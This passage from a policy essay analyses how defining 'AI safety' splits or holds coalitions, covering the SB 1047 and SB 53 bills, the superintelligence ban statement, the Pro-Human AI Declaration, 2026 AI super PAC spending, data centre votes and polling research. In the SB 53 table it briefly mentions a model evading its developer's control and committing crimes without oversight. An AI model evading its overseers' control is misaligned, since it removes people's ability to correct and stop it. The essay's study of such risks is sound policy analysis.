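If Cruz was right, the coalition would have lost, instead of winning 99 to 1, had one senator decided differently. The compromise would have divided the coalition by specifying which harms states could still regulate. It would have given Blackburn most of what she wanted and given very little to the people worried about discrimination or catastrophe.

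The alliance came together again in 2026 against the Great American AI Act, another attempt to override state laws with a federal one, known as preemption. MacKenzie, in *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress*, reports opposition from lawmakers in 42 states. In a letter published by Check My Ads, campaign groups asked Congress to set a federal "floor" that states could build on. Although this is a positive demand, the groups can share it fairly easily because they do not have to agree on what each state should build.

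### Two California bills

California's legislators had to specify which dangers their AI bills covered. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, wrote SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, and SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year later. Both bills dealt with catastrophes and left bias and ordinary consumer harms to other laws.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
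|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, at a cost above $100 million; some modified versions too | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the fullest duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million a year |
| Size of harm | "Mass casualties", or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks or a model's own conduct | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident |
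| Causes of harm | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, crimes by a model with little oversight, and other harms of "comparable severity" | Expert-level help with such weapons, cyberattacks or serious crimes by a model without meaningful oversight, and a model evading its developer's or user's control |
| Main duties | Take reasonable care to prevent the harm, be able to shut the model down, hire outside auditors every year | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents to the state, protect whistleblowers |
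| Penalties | For violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% | Up to $1 million per violation |

If a model helped a criminal make a nerve agent that killed 60 people, both definitions would cover it. SB 1047 would have let the state sue the developer for failing to take reasonable care. SB 53 requires the developer to publish a plan for such risks, follow it and report the incident, but releasing the model is not itself a violation.

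Several opponents of SB 1047 were more receptive to SB 53. Meta, which had opposed SB 1047, called SB 53 a positive step. OpenAI had also opposed SB 1047, and although it did not endorse SB 53, it welcomed parts of the bill after Newsom signed it. Anthropic, which had said only that the amended SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its costs, endorsed SB 53. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz remained critical. Encode, a youth-led campaign group, sponsored both bills, even though SB 53 imposed weaker duties.

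SB 53's lighter duties explain these moves better than its definition does. Companies' lawyers probably liked the more exact casualty threshold and the removal of the open-ended category of comparable harms. But the definition covers much the same dangers as SB 1047's, and is more explicit about loss of control. Newsom's stated reasons for the veto also support this explanation. He complained that SB 1047 focused only on the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a "false sense of security". Yet he signed SB 53, which kept the same computing threshold and added a test of company size.

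Other circumstances had also changed since the veto. Newsom had asked a group of experts for advice, and their June 2025 report recommended transparency and incident reporting. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who helped lead the group, had publicly opposed SB 1047. Congress had also just tried to stop states from regulating AI.

Support for SB 1047 also extended beyond people worried about extinction, despite the narrow definition. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women both backed the bill, though neither is mainly concerned with biological weapons.

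### A ban on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement whose signatories made a single demand, a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and control it, and until the public strongly supported building it. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes superintelligence as AI vastly more capable than humans.

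The signatories included Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 soon afterwards and called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. They could sign for different reasons. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* mentions national security and possible human extinction, among other concerns, but signatories didn't have to say which mattered most to them.

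Yet the demand was exact enough to exclude people. A company trying to build superintelligence could endorse "responsible AI" without changing its plans, but it could not honestly sign this statement. The statement is therefore a better test of agreement than most AI principles, even though people outside the industry gave up very little by signing it.

To turn the statement into law, legislators would have to settle what it leaves vague: which systems count as superintelligent, how many scientists make a consensus and how to measure public buy-in. Someone who thinks safe superintelligence is five years away and someone who thinks it is impossible can both sign the statement now, but they would disagree about when to lift the ban.

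### Thirty-three principles for "pro-human" AI

The Future of Life Institute then helped build a coalition around a new term, "pro-human". On 4 March 2026 the institute and its partners released *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which they had drafted in several workshops and ratified in New Orleans. Hardin (2026) writes in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* that the purpose was to "clearly define the goals" of the movement.

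The declaration has 33 principles. It repeats the call to prohibit superintelligence and also calls for off-switches for powerful systems, tests of chatbots for effects such as suicidal thoughts, a ban on AI monopolies, shared prosperity, and criminal penalties for some executives. It defines its cause by combining the concerns of many groups. A teachers' union, a church, and a researcher who fears extinction can each find their own concern in the text, and each accepts the others' principles in return.

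Bannon endorsed it, as did President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the Signal Foundation's president Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the AI industry from the ethics side. Organisational supporters included the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders. The length of the full list is a poor measure of political weight, since it also includes a company called Travel Lemming and a network that researches extraterrestrial intelligence.

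Some of the agreement depends on what the drafters left out. None of the 33 principles mentions bias or discrimination. These are the main concern of many AI ethics researchers, but conservatives such as Bannon might have resisted including them. Nor do the principles mention data centres, which divide the unions, or age checks, which divide child safety groups from privacy campaigners. Some of the principles that were included are easy to accept because they are general. "Shared Prosperity", for example, could mean a tax on AI companies or only cheaper goods.

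The Project Liberty Institute, a signatory that wants people to have more control over their data, attached a note in "strong support" of the vision but warned that the provisions on liability and competition would "need elaboration". People who agree that developers should be liable may still disagree about whether a company should pay when a user ignores its warnings.

The institute also commissioned an online poll of 1,004 likely voters on 19 and 20 February 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026), 80% preferred AI that serves people under firm rules, and 10% preferred fast development with light regulation. Among Kamala Harris's voters, 89% chose the first option, as did 73% of Trump's. The poll also found that 73% wanted limits on AI that makes children emotionally dependent and 72% wanted companies to be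 responsible for harms. Prohibiting superintelligence until it is safe had the support of 69%, and 9% opposed it.

The 80% is weak evidence of agreement on a programme. The winning option combined human control, privacy, protection of children, limits on concentrated power and corporate accountability, so a respondent could choose it for any one of them. The single-issue questions are more useful, but respondents did not have to trade one aim against another, and the poll did not test whether the label "pro-human" itself attracts anyone.

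It is hard to find a law that the declaration has influenced. Five days after the declaration was released, the institute announced that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, had directed state agencies to work with it on training crisis counsellors and on a form for reporting AI harms. That was an executive partnership, and it came so soon that planning for it probably began before the declaration.

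The new term, "pro-human", spread anyway. In September 2026 Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders were due to appear at the same "pro-human" event (Curi 2026, *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI*). More than 50 organisations have formed a separate Pro-Human AI Coalition, which says it wants AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair". This description comes close to bringing back the old vague words under the new term.

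Opponents have started to claim the "pro-human" label as well. The Alliance for the Future, which supports temporary federal preemption, published "The Most Pro-Human Position on Artificial Intelligence", an article that questions the sceptics' use of the label. Nobody owns the term, so a list of thirty-three principles cannot prevent this. The Open Source Initiative likewise could not stop Meta from calling its models open source.

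### Campaign money in the 2026 elections

People who wanted stricter AI rules campaigned as separate groups in the November 2026 congressional elections. They worked mainly through super PACs, which can spend unlimited money on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

Public First, a network that gets much of its money from Anthropic, wants binding rules for the leading AI companies and supports candidates of both parties. It also tried to build conservative support with a $15 million project, which *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported in July.

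The populist groups mostly tried to punish candidates. Technology workers and unions launched the Guardrails Alliance in June with $5 million (Constantin 2026, *Guardrails Alliance*). Its sister group sent a letter warning politicians of "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety rules (Gold 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). Tomorrow Together bought $2.5 million of advertisements against two Republican senators, Jon Husted and Roger Marshall (Gold 2026, *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*). It was trying to make AI rules a Democratic cause, while Public First sought support from both parties.

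Both faced Leading the Future, a network funded largely by Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife. It wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws.

*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), the post-election edition of the field guide, puts spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million: $44.4 million by the safety and populist groups and $27.9 million by the industry side. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites another tracker's total of $79 million across 68 seats. On either count, the industry's opponents had plenty of money, much of it from an AI company.

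| Network | Aim | Results in November |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light rules, one national law | Lost all three of the competitive races it had picked; won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Binding rules with support in both parties | Its Democrats won, including Wiener; its Republicans mostly lost |
| Tomorrow Together and the Guardrails Alliance | Make AI industry money a liability | All 11 of their targets lost |

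The populists' perfect record is weak evidence of their influence. Both groups targeted Husted, so the 11 targets were ten people. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that wave. The same caution applies to the other two networks, since Leading the Future's three losing candidates were Republicans and Public First's results divided almost exactly by party.

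One Florida race suggests that party mattered more than AI policy. Leading the Future backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and Public First backed the Republican, Scott Singer. The Democrat won there too. The populists' best evidence is that Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat whom the Guardrails Alliance opposed, lost despite the wave, but many other things could have decided a single race.

A primary is a better test, because the candidates belong to the same party. In June, the candidates in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th district included Alex Bores, co-author of a state law on powerful AI models, and Micah Lasher. By Gage's count, safety groups spent $21.3 million for Bores and an affiliate of Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him. Lasher won by 39% to 35%. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and had about $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg,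 so his win is little evidence that voters opposed regulation.

The advertising makes it even harder to read the results as a verdict on AI, because some of it told voters little about AI policy. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One advertisement praised a Democrat in Utah who had "fought back against MAGA", Trump's movement, and another called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior".

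### Which side is the Alliance for a Better Future on?

Gage classes the Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group founded in 2026, as "pro-AI" and an ally of Leading the Future. Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* describes nearly the opposite. The group's classification affects the count because it spent about $2 million on three Republican Senate candidates, who all lost.

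The Alliance for Better Future wants stricter rules, according to its own documents. In *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards* (2026), it calls for safeguards and corporate liability, and accuses technology companies of seeking "regulatory and legal amnesty". In *Fighting for a Better Future*, Littlejohn, the chair of its policy council, traces the group to a group chat of conservatives who had fought the moratorium on state laws. Their slogan was "no preemption without protection", meaning that Congress should override state laws only if it passes strong protections of its own. The Alliance backed three candidates, including Collins, who had sponsored the amendment against the moratorium.

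The Alliance for a Better Future also calls itself "pro-innovation", which may explain the "pro-AI" label, and its name is easy to confuse with that of the Alliance for the Future. The latter did sign Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026), which urged Congress to preempt state laws temporarily. Early reports also mistakenly counted the Heritage Foundation as a member of the Alliance for a Better Future. The group's launch release had listed Heritage, but a correction to Mitchell (2026), *Big Tech in the Crosshairs of New Coalition With Lots to Spend*, says that Heritage does not belong.

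So the three defeats belong with those of the Republicans Public First backed, not with the industry's losses. They add to the evidence that conservative supporters of AI rules had a bad election, though so did most Republicans in close races.

### Data centres

The clearest votes on AI that November were on data centres. Voters went against them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, almost 20 of which were in Ohio. Supporters of Trump and of the populist left had found a shared cause in opposing data centres, although Trump had said that communities that reject them would end up "backwards and poor", according to TechRadar's *SuperPACs are funneling millions of dollars into pro-AI candidates*.

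As in the Senate vote, people could agree to stop something without agreeing on why. One resident might fear higher electricity bills and another might fear losing a job to AI. Neither had to define safety, because the ballot offered a definite choice.

But these votes are poor evidence of support for other AI laws. Someone who opposes a data centre because of the electricity bill may have no view on superintelligence, and a developer blocked in one county may build in the next. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but the question combined the two. Opposing data centres is also divisive, because construction unions want the jobs and even some populists think AI regulation shouldn't be tied to that fight.

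### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety and others released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accused Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, of weakening its safety pledges and of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". They concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported more than 1,000 signatories six days later. The share sale raised more than $81 billion.

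The signatories are even more varied than those of the Pro-Human Declaration. They include Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, better known online as Beff Jezos, a leading advocate of building AI faster. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, also names Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models. Tim Estes, who chairs the Alliance for a Better Future, signed too.

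They probably had different complaints in mind. Soares can object that Anthropic is building dangerous systems, while Verdon can object that it uses talk of danger to win rules that favour it. Both can agree with the statement because it never defines a safe AI company. Anthropic's main rivals would presumably fail Soares's standard too, and Verdon may doubt that the standard is worth having. The statement resembles Critch's march for justice much more than the Senate vote did, since the signatories share a judgment about a company but agree on hardly any policy that would follow from it.

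Some of the specific charges do not depend on what "safe" means. For example, anyone can compare Anthropic's old pledges with its new ones. But the statement does not show whether Anthropic is safer than OpenAI or Google. It accuses Anthropic's rivals of taking part in the same race, and singles out Anthropic for presenting itself as a safety company.

The statement also exposed a conflict among people who use "AI safety" in the narrow sense. Anthropic had given $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, the main source of money for the safety faction's election campaign. Two weeks after the election, the Center for AI Safety was leading a public attack on Anthropic. The conflict is open, but the critics and Public First can still support the same laws, so this looks more like a fracture than a splintering. The conflict arose even though most people involved already agreed that safety includes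 preventing human extinction.

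## What surveys show when a slogan is spelled out

It is hard to tell from the 2026 elections how much support a slogan loses when it is defined, because party loyalty and advertising also affected the results. Pollsters can estimate this better by asking people what they think of a slogan, telling them more about what it involves, and asking again.

### "Medicare for All"

Medicare is the US government's health insurance, mainly for people aged 65 and over. "Medicare for All", the slogan Bernie Sanders made famous in 2016, promises public insurance for everyone. *KFF Health Tracking Poll* (Kirzinger, Muñana and Brodie, 2019) reports a telephone survey of 1,190 American adults by KFF, a health policy organisation. KFF asked about "a national health plan, sometimes called Medicare-for-all", in which all Americans would get their insurance "from a single government plan". The plan had 56% in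 favour and 42% against, a net support of +14 points. KFF then asked whether people would favour the plan if they heard that it would have particular effects.

| What people heard about the plan | Net support (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | +14 |
| It would guarantee health insurance as a right | +45 |
| It would eliminate premiums and reduce out-of-pocket costs | +37 |
| It would eliminate private health insurance companies | −21 |
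| It would require most Americans to pay more in taxes | −23 |
| It would threaten the current Medicare program | −28 |
| It would delay some people's tests and treatments | −44 |

Defining the slogan does not fully explain these swings. The opening question already described a single government plan, so KFF never measured support for the slogan alone. Kirzinger and colleagues also call the added statements arguments, and most of them are. For example, opponents predict that the plan would cause delays, but a supporter would deny that it has to.

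The statement about private insurers comes closest to a definition, because they would have little to do if everyone were on one government plan. Many people had apparently missed this, since 55% of those under 65 with employer insurance thought they could keep their current coverage. Spelling out the consequence cut net support by 35 points, although "eliminate" is a harsh word for it.

The statement about taxes cut net support by 37 points, equivalent to 18 or 19% of the public changing sides, even though 77% already knew that they would have to pay more. Many of those who knew probably gave the taxes more weight once an interviewer mentioned them. New information alone is a less likely explanation, because about four-fifths of the 23% who hadn't known would have to have started as supporters and then switched.

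A few weeks later CNN asked whether the government should provide national health insurance for all Americans "even if this would require higher taxes", and 54% said yes, according to KFF's *Tracking Public Opinion on National Health Plan*. CNN's question left out the slogan and the idea of a single plan, so the two polls are not strictly comparable. But a proposal may lose fewer supporters when its cost is stated from the start than when the cost is raised later as an objection.

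The slogan could also have referred to a more popular policy. In the KFF poll, 74% favoured an optional programme like Medicare, open to anyone. Bloomberg's report on the poll, excerpted in KFF Health News' *Americans Support Medicare For All In Theory*, noted that the term might mean different things to different candidates. A candidate who defined it as the optional programme might have gained voters, but would probably have angered activists who wanted to replace private insurance altogether.

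### Do voters punish vagueness?

Each KFF statement made the plan more precise and also gave people a reason to like or dislike it. *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity* (Tomz and Van Houweling, 2009) reports an experiment designed to isolate the effect of vagueness, conducted online in August 2007 with a nationally representative sample of 1,001 American adults.

Each person first chose one of seven positions on government services, from a large increase to a large decrease. They then chose between a candidate with an exact position and a vague one, who might promise to increase services without saying how much. Later they saw the same contest presented as a new pair of candidates, with the vague candidate now taking the middle position of the earlier range, in this example a medium increase. Vagueness had attracted people who chose the vague candidate but not the exact replacement,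 and repelled those who did the reverse.

Vagueness made very little difference. Without party labels, being vague gained candidates 39 votes and lost them 35 in 482 comparisons, a net gain of 0.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 4). When the candidates were labelled Democrat and Republican, the net gain was 2.1 points (0 to 4). Most of that came from members of the candidate's own party, who tended to assume that a vague candidate was closer to their own view than the middle of the range implied. They were much less inclined to assume the worst about a vague candidate from the other party. This plausibly explains how a rallying term keeps its supporters, but the gain within the candidate's own party was only six votes.

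People judged a vague position more harshly when they could compare it directly with an exact version. When neither candidate had a party label and the exact candidate's position was in the middle of the vague candidate's range, only 32% chose the vague candidate. Tomz and Van Houweling suspect that some respondents took the description of the vague candidate as a criticism. When the candidates had party labels, the vote split evenly.

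Later research has found both benefits and harms from vagueness. In *Medicare for All, Some, or None?*, Simas studied Kamala Harris's unclear position on health care in the 2020 presidential race. Ambiguity gave Harris little or no advantage over two leading Democratic rivals. Among some respondents it hurt her against Elizabeth Warren, and it also made her less popular relative to Donald Trump.

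The 2007 experiment also tested a milder vagueness than that of "AI safety". A promise to increase services leaves only the amount open, while "safety" could be about loans, chatbots or extinction, so someone who cares about just one of these has more to lose from a definition.

### Which AI risks would people act on?

One proposal would split "AI safety" into preventing AI from causing harm and limiting what AI may say. Its advocate guesses, based on conversations rather than a survey, that almost everybody would support preventing harm and that many people would strongly oppose limits on what AI may say. The guess is plausible, but the two aims overlap. For example, a developer who stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent is limiting what it says in order to prevent harm.

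*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on how people respond to different AI risks. The study tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. In each, they picked the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages, with actions such as signing a petition in mind.

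Jobs scored highest, followed by children. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups. It did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24, coming fourth. The weapons of mass destruction theme scored modestly and appealed mostly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

This method ranks messages but does not show how many people each would persuade. One of the six themes has to come last, even if all of them are persuasive. People may also support a policy without finding its theme the most compelling. In the Pro-Human AI Declaration's poll, for instance, most people wanted to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe.

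People who say a message is compelling don't necessarily act on it. Trippenbach and colleagues report that people in focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with political action. Many thought it was up to them to retrain. The highest-scoring theme may therefore be weaker in a real campaign than the ranking suggests.

Messages about existential risk might have done better with different wording. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a message test in which vivid stories seemed more effective at raising concern, especially if they showed people affected by the danger. But Trippenbach and colleagues also varied the style of their messages and found that theme mattered more than style.

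A longer explanation can change minds, at least in a willing audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of 89 people who attended a talk and discussion at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The audience had chosen to come and was already unusually worried, so the result is weak evidence about the general public.

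Neuroscience News describes three online experiments, run by political scientists at the University of Zurich, that bear on the AI ethics researchers' complaint about talk of extinction. More than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain took part. Some read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present problems such as discrimination. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. The public therefore does not seem to treat the narrow and wide meanings of safety as competing concerns, at least in the short run.

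None of these tests varied the name while keeping the policy the same. A pollster could do that by describing one programme of model testing to everyone, calling it "AI safety" for a random half and "AI security" for the rest. An Ipsos survey described in Policy Magazine's *Ipsos Global Survey* is closer to a test of names. It found that 51% of people were confident about "narrow" AI, such as translation and spam filters, and that confidence dropped when they heard "artificial general intelligence" or "super intelligence". But these terms refer to different technologies, which people can reasonably trust to different degrees, so the drop does not show how much the words themselves matter.

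### Did fear of losing control fall by half?

Survey figures from the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for responsible AI, are not reliable enough to show that the public is becoming less worried about losing control of AI. The foundation reported that this concern fell from 67% to 36% in two years. If that drop were real, advocates who defined safety as keeping control would be tying the word to a worry that fewer people share.

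Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) surveyed more than 10,000 people. Trippenbach and colleagues say the survey was conducted in June 2025, with about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. It could supply only the later figure, so the 67% would have to come from an earlier survey. The claim includes no evidence that the two surveys asked similar people the same question. Trippenbach and Scala, who work at Seismic, cite the foundation's report for nearly the opposite conclusion, that concern was holding steady at around 60%.

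Other polls also make a collapse look unlikely. Entrepreneur's *Over 70% of Americans Fear AI Replacing Jobs* reports that 67% of Americans in an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll were concerned that AI would have uncontrollable consequences. GZERO Media (2026) reported in June that loss of human control was among the most common fears in an international poll by Public First, a firm unconnected with the American campaign group Public First Action.

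Pollsters can produce a large apparent fall just by counting answers differently. Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* reports that in the summer of 2025, 85% of 1,509 American adults were concerned about this. Without the 27% who were only "somewhat" concerned, the total is 58%. Comparing a poll that counts the "somewhat" answers with one that leaves them out could therefore account for most of a 31-point drop.

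### Voters and organised groups

In these surveys, the content of a definition mattered far more than its precision. Each KFF statement moved net support by more than 20 points, while Tomz and Van Houweling's candidates lost only a point or two by being exact. The public's reaction to AI safety would therefore probably depend on what its definition included. A definition that mentioned children would be easier to campaign on than one that covered only extinction.

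Members of an organised coalition are in a different position from people answering a poll. A respondent decides in a few seconds, gives up nothing by saying yes, and may never hear of the definition again. WWF had experts who read the EU's draft criteria for burning wood, and it could walk out with four other groups. Senator Blackburn helped defeat a compromise on state AI laws by changing her mind, which would not show up in a national poll. But organisations can also bargain, as the supporters of the Pro-Human declaration did, while a respondent can only accept or reject the pollster's wording.

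Organised groups also have more influence when the public pays little attention. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that elites and institutions largely decide policy on issues the public considers unimportant. In a June 2025 Seismic survey, people ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. AI has become more prominent since then, partly because of the fight over data centres, so politicians may now have to worry more about how voters would react to a definition.

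Voters may first hear of a definition from its opponents. Once a bill specifies what "safety" requires, a hostile super PAC can advertise the least popular requirement. The KFF results suggest this could work even when most voters already know about the requirement.

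## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The outcomes of past attempts to define a coalition's term are better evidence of how an organised group will react to a definition than opinion polls, which reveal little about this. A coalition fractures when its members quarrel and form separate blocs, and splinters when they stop working together.

| Term | Who defined it | What was at stake | Decision rule | The coalition | The policy |
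|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe of Knowledge | Nobody; each government read it its own way | Voluntary benchmarks | Agreement among governments | Survived | Shared goals for education |
| Solidarity in asylum | European Commission | Who takes in refugees | Negotiation among governments | Fractured | No compulsory relocation |
| Environmentally sustainable | European Commission, under an EU law | Investment and reporting duties | Criteria stand unless a large majority objects | Fractured; five NGOs left an advisory group | In force, with gas and nuclear power |
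| Human cloning | Two rival camps at the UN | A worldwide ban | Consensus by custom, then majority votes | Splintered | No treaty, only an ambiguous declaration |
| Death, 1980 | Three national bodies of lawyers and doctors | When doctors may stop treatment or take organs | Each state legislature decides | Survived | Law in 37 states |
| Death, 2020 to 2023 | A drafting committee, unsuccessfully | The same, plus families' consent | Broad agreement before any text went to the states | Fractured | The 1980 text remains |
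| Dangerous climate change | Governments at the UN | A world goal with voluntary pledges | Consensus | Survived, though the United States left twice | An exact goal that the pledges miss |
| Free software, 1998 | A group that took the name "open source" | Appeal to companies | Each programmer chooses | Fractured, but kept sharing code | Spread throughout the industry |
| Open source AI | Open Source Initiative | Reputation and a legal exemption | The initiative decides; companies may ignore it | Fractured | Little effect on the best-known companies |
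| Trustworthy AI | An expert group, then EU legislators | Bans, duties and fines | Majorities in Parliament and Council | Fractured, but kept negotiating | Binding law, partly postponed |
| Responsible military AI | Governments at three summits | Nothing binding | Each state chooses whether to sign | Shrank from 61 states to 45 | Non-binding texts |
| AI safety institutes | British and American governments | The remit of two public bodies | Government decision | Lost some goodwill | Security tests continued; bias lost priority |

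None of these coalitions dissolved, and only the one on cloning clearly splintered. Usually the people involved quarreled but kept dealing with one another.

### Disagreements about values and about facts

One might expect a coalition to survive a disagreement about facts, because evidence can settle it, and to break over one about values. The cloning case fits, because no experiment could settle governments' disagreement over whether destroying an embryo was wrong. The 2016 research agenda for AI safety also fits, because people could work on it together even if their predictions about superhuman machines differed.

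The American definition of death is nearly the reverse case. In 1980, people who disagreed about souls and consciousness agreed on a law. Their agreement broke down forty years later, partly because of facts about hormones and long survival in patients declared brain-dead.

The two kinds of disagreement are also hard to tell apart. Satoh, Gronow and colleagues (2025), in *Coalition Opportunity Structures and Advocacy Coordination in Consensus and Majoritarian Democracies*, point out that people in many countries treat nuclear power almost as a matter of principle, though it may look like just a means of cutting emissions. In some European countries that conflict has faded, partly because Green parties changed their stance. Tubakovic and Cino Pagliarello distinguish beliefs about what a policy will do from beliefs about whether its results are desirable, and argue that both can change. In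 their education case, governments with different aims came to want the same cooperation.

It seems to matter more whether people's values lead them to different demands. In 1980, nearly the same patients counted as dead under each of the main concepts of death, while on cloning the two sides wanted opposite rules for laboratories.

### Money and legal duties

Most of the cases fit the idea that a definition causes trouble when money or legal duties depend on it. Economists distinguished weak from strong sustainability without causing a walkout, but the EU's list of green investments caused one. Governments could all support solidarity until it required them to take in particular people.

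The AI Act fits the pattern worst, because it carries the heaviest fines in the table and its opponents kept negotiating until it passed. But a company in the EU cannot escape the Act by leaving a coalition, so staying in one is weak evidence of support.

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, tested a similar idea on 211 global environmental treaties. They recorded whether each treaty contained quantified targets, such as emission limits, and counted the countries that had ratified it by 2006. Treaties with quantified targets had about 30% fewer ratifications, after allowing for age, subject and other features, though the standard error is compatible with anything from about 4% to 49% fewer. Provisions for monitoring or enforcement made no measurable difference, perhaps because most were too weak to deter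 countries from ratifying.

So exact targets seem to reduce the number of countries that join a treaty. But treaties with exact targets usually also demand more of their members, and Bernauer and colleagues recorded only whether a treaty had targets, not how demanding they were. They also suspect that negotiators weakened some treaties to attract members. If so, the true deterrent effect is larger than their estimate.

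Governments can make up for the loss by offering something in return. Treaties that promised money or technical help to all members had 79% more ratifications, and those that promised it to developing countries had more than seven times as many. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer combined exact targets, enforcement and aid for poorer countries. In these data it had 164 ratifications, almost as many as the 170 for the UN climate convention, which had no quantified targets.

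### Consensus or a majority

When every member has a veto, anyone who dislikes a definition can stop the whole project. The cloning talks fit this pattern, because the custom of consensus helped a minority hold up the narrow treaty. The AI Act also fits, because the objectors had no veto and a majority could outvote them. The Paris Agreement fits worst, since it needed consensus among nearly 200 governments and got it.

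The details of a majority rule can matter as much as the choice between majority and consensus. Either Parliament or the EU's governments could have blocked the Commission's criteria for gas and nuclear power, but according to DW's *European Parliament backs 'green' gas and nuclear energy* (2022), 20 of the 27 governments would have had to object. The conservation groups had less reason to stay because they had so little chance of winning a vote.

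Comparative research gives this explanation little support. In the treaties that Bernauer and colleagues studied, giving every member a veto over later decisions did not significantly change how many countries joined. Satoh and colleagues compared climate policy networks in nine countries and found that the more a country's institutions rely on majority rule, the more organisations coordinate with partners who already agree with them. Organisations cooperate more broadly in countries where major policy needs wider agreement. A consensus rule may therefore both strengthen dissenters and get people used to working with their opponents. But Satoh and colleagues studied whole political systems, and did not track what happens when someone defines a term.

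### Who controlled the definition

People may accept a definition more readily if they helped to write it. In 1980 three American bodies with rival definitions of death replaced them with a joint text. The NGOs on the EU's sustainable finance panel also helped with the criteria, but left after the Commission repeatedly overruled them.

The attempt to revise the definition of death fits this explanation worst. The drafters invited many of their likely critics to observe, but having a say did not give people a common aim, and the drafters still could not find a text that enough of them would accept.

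Knowing who controls a definition helps to predict who will feel cheated by it, but is a poor guide to whether the coalition will hold. The European Commission promoted both "Europe of Knowledge" and "solidarity". It succeeded with the first, whose meaning it let governments decide, and failed with the second, which it tied to compulsory relocation. The British government narrowed its safety institute's remit on its own and lost little besides goodwill.

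### Leaving under another name

A second name can let people stop arguing over the first. "Open source" did this in 1998, and the adjectives "weak" and "strong" did much the same for economists. The EU taxonomy had no separate label for gas, so the NGOs had to accept gas being called "sustainable" or stop endorsing the list.

Cloning is the clearest exception. Delegates already had separate names for reproductive and research cloning, and could have negotiated a treaty on each. Supporters of a total ban refused because they wanted to stop research cloning, whatever it was called. A new name helps groups that want different things if each can pursue its own goal, but not if one group wants to stop the other.

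### Was it the definition or the defeat?

When a group leaves a coalition over a definition, it has usually also lost the argument about what the definition should include. It may have left because the term was defined at all or because it lost that argument, and in most of the cases we cannot tell which.

A few cases involved only a definition or only a defeat. Some coalitions defined a term without clearly defeating anyone, and they held. In the Paris Agreement, for instance, island states got 1.5°C and others could still cite 2°C. People can also lose while a term stays vague. In 2019 the consumer organisation BEUC stayed in the expert group after the red lines were dropped from the EU's loosely worded guidelines on trustworthy AI. In 2022, after losing over exact criteria for sustainable investment, it left the panel that had worked on them.

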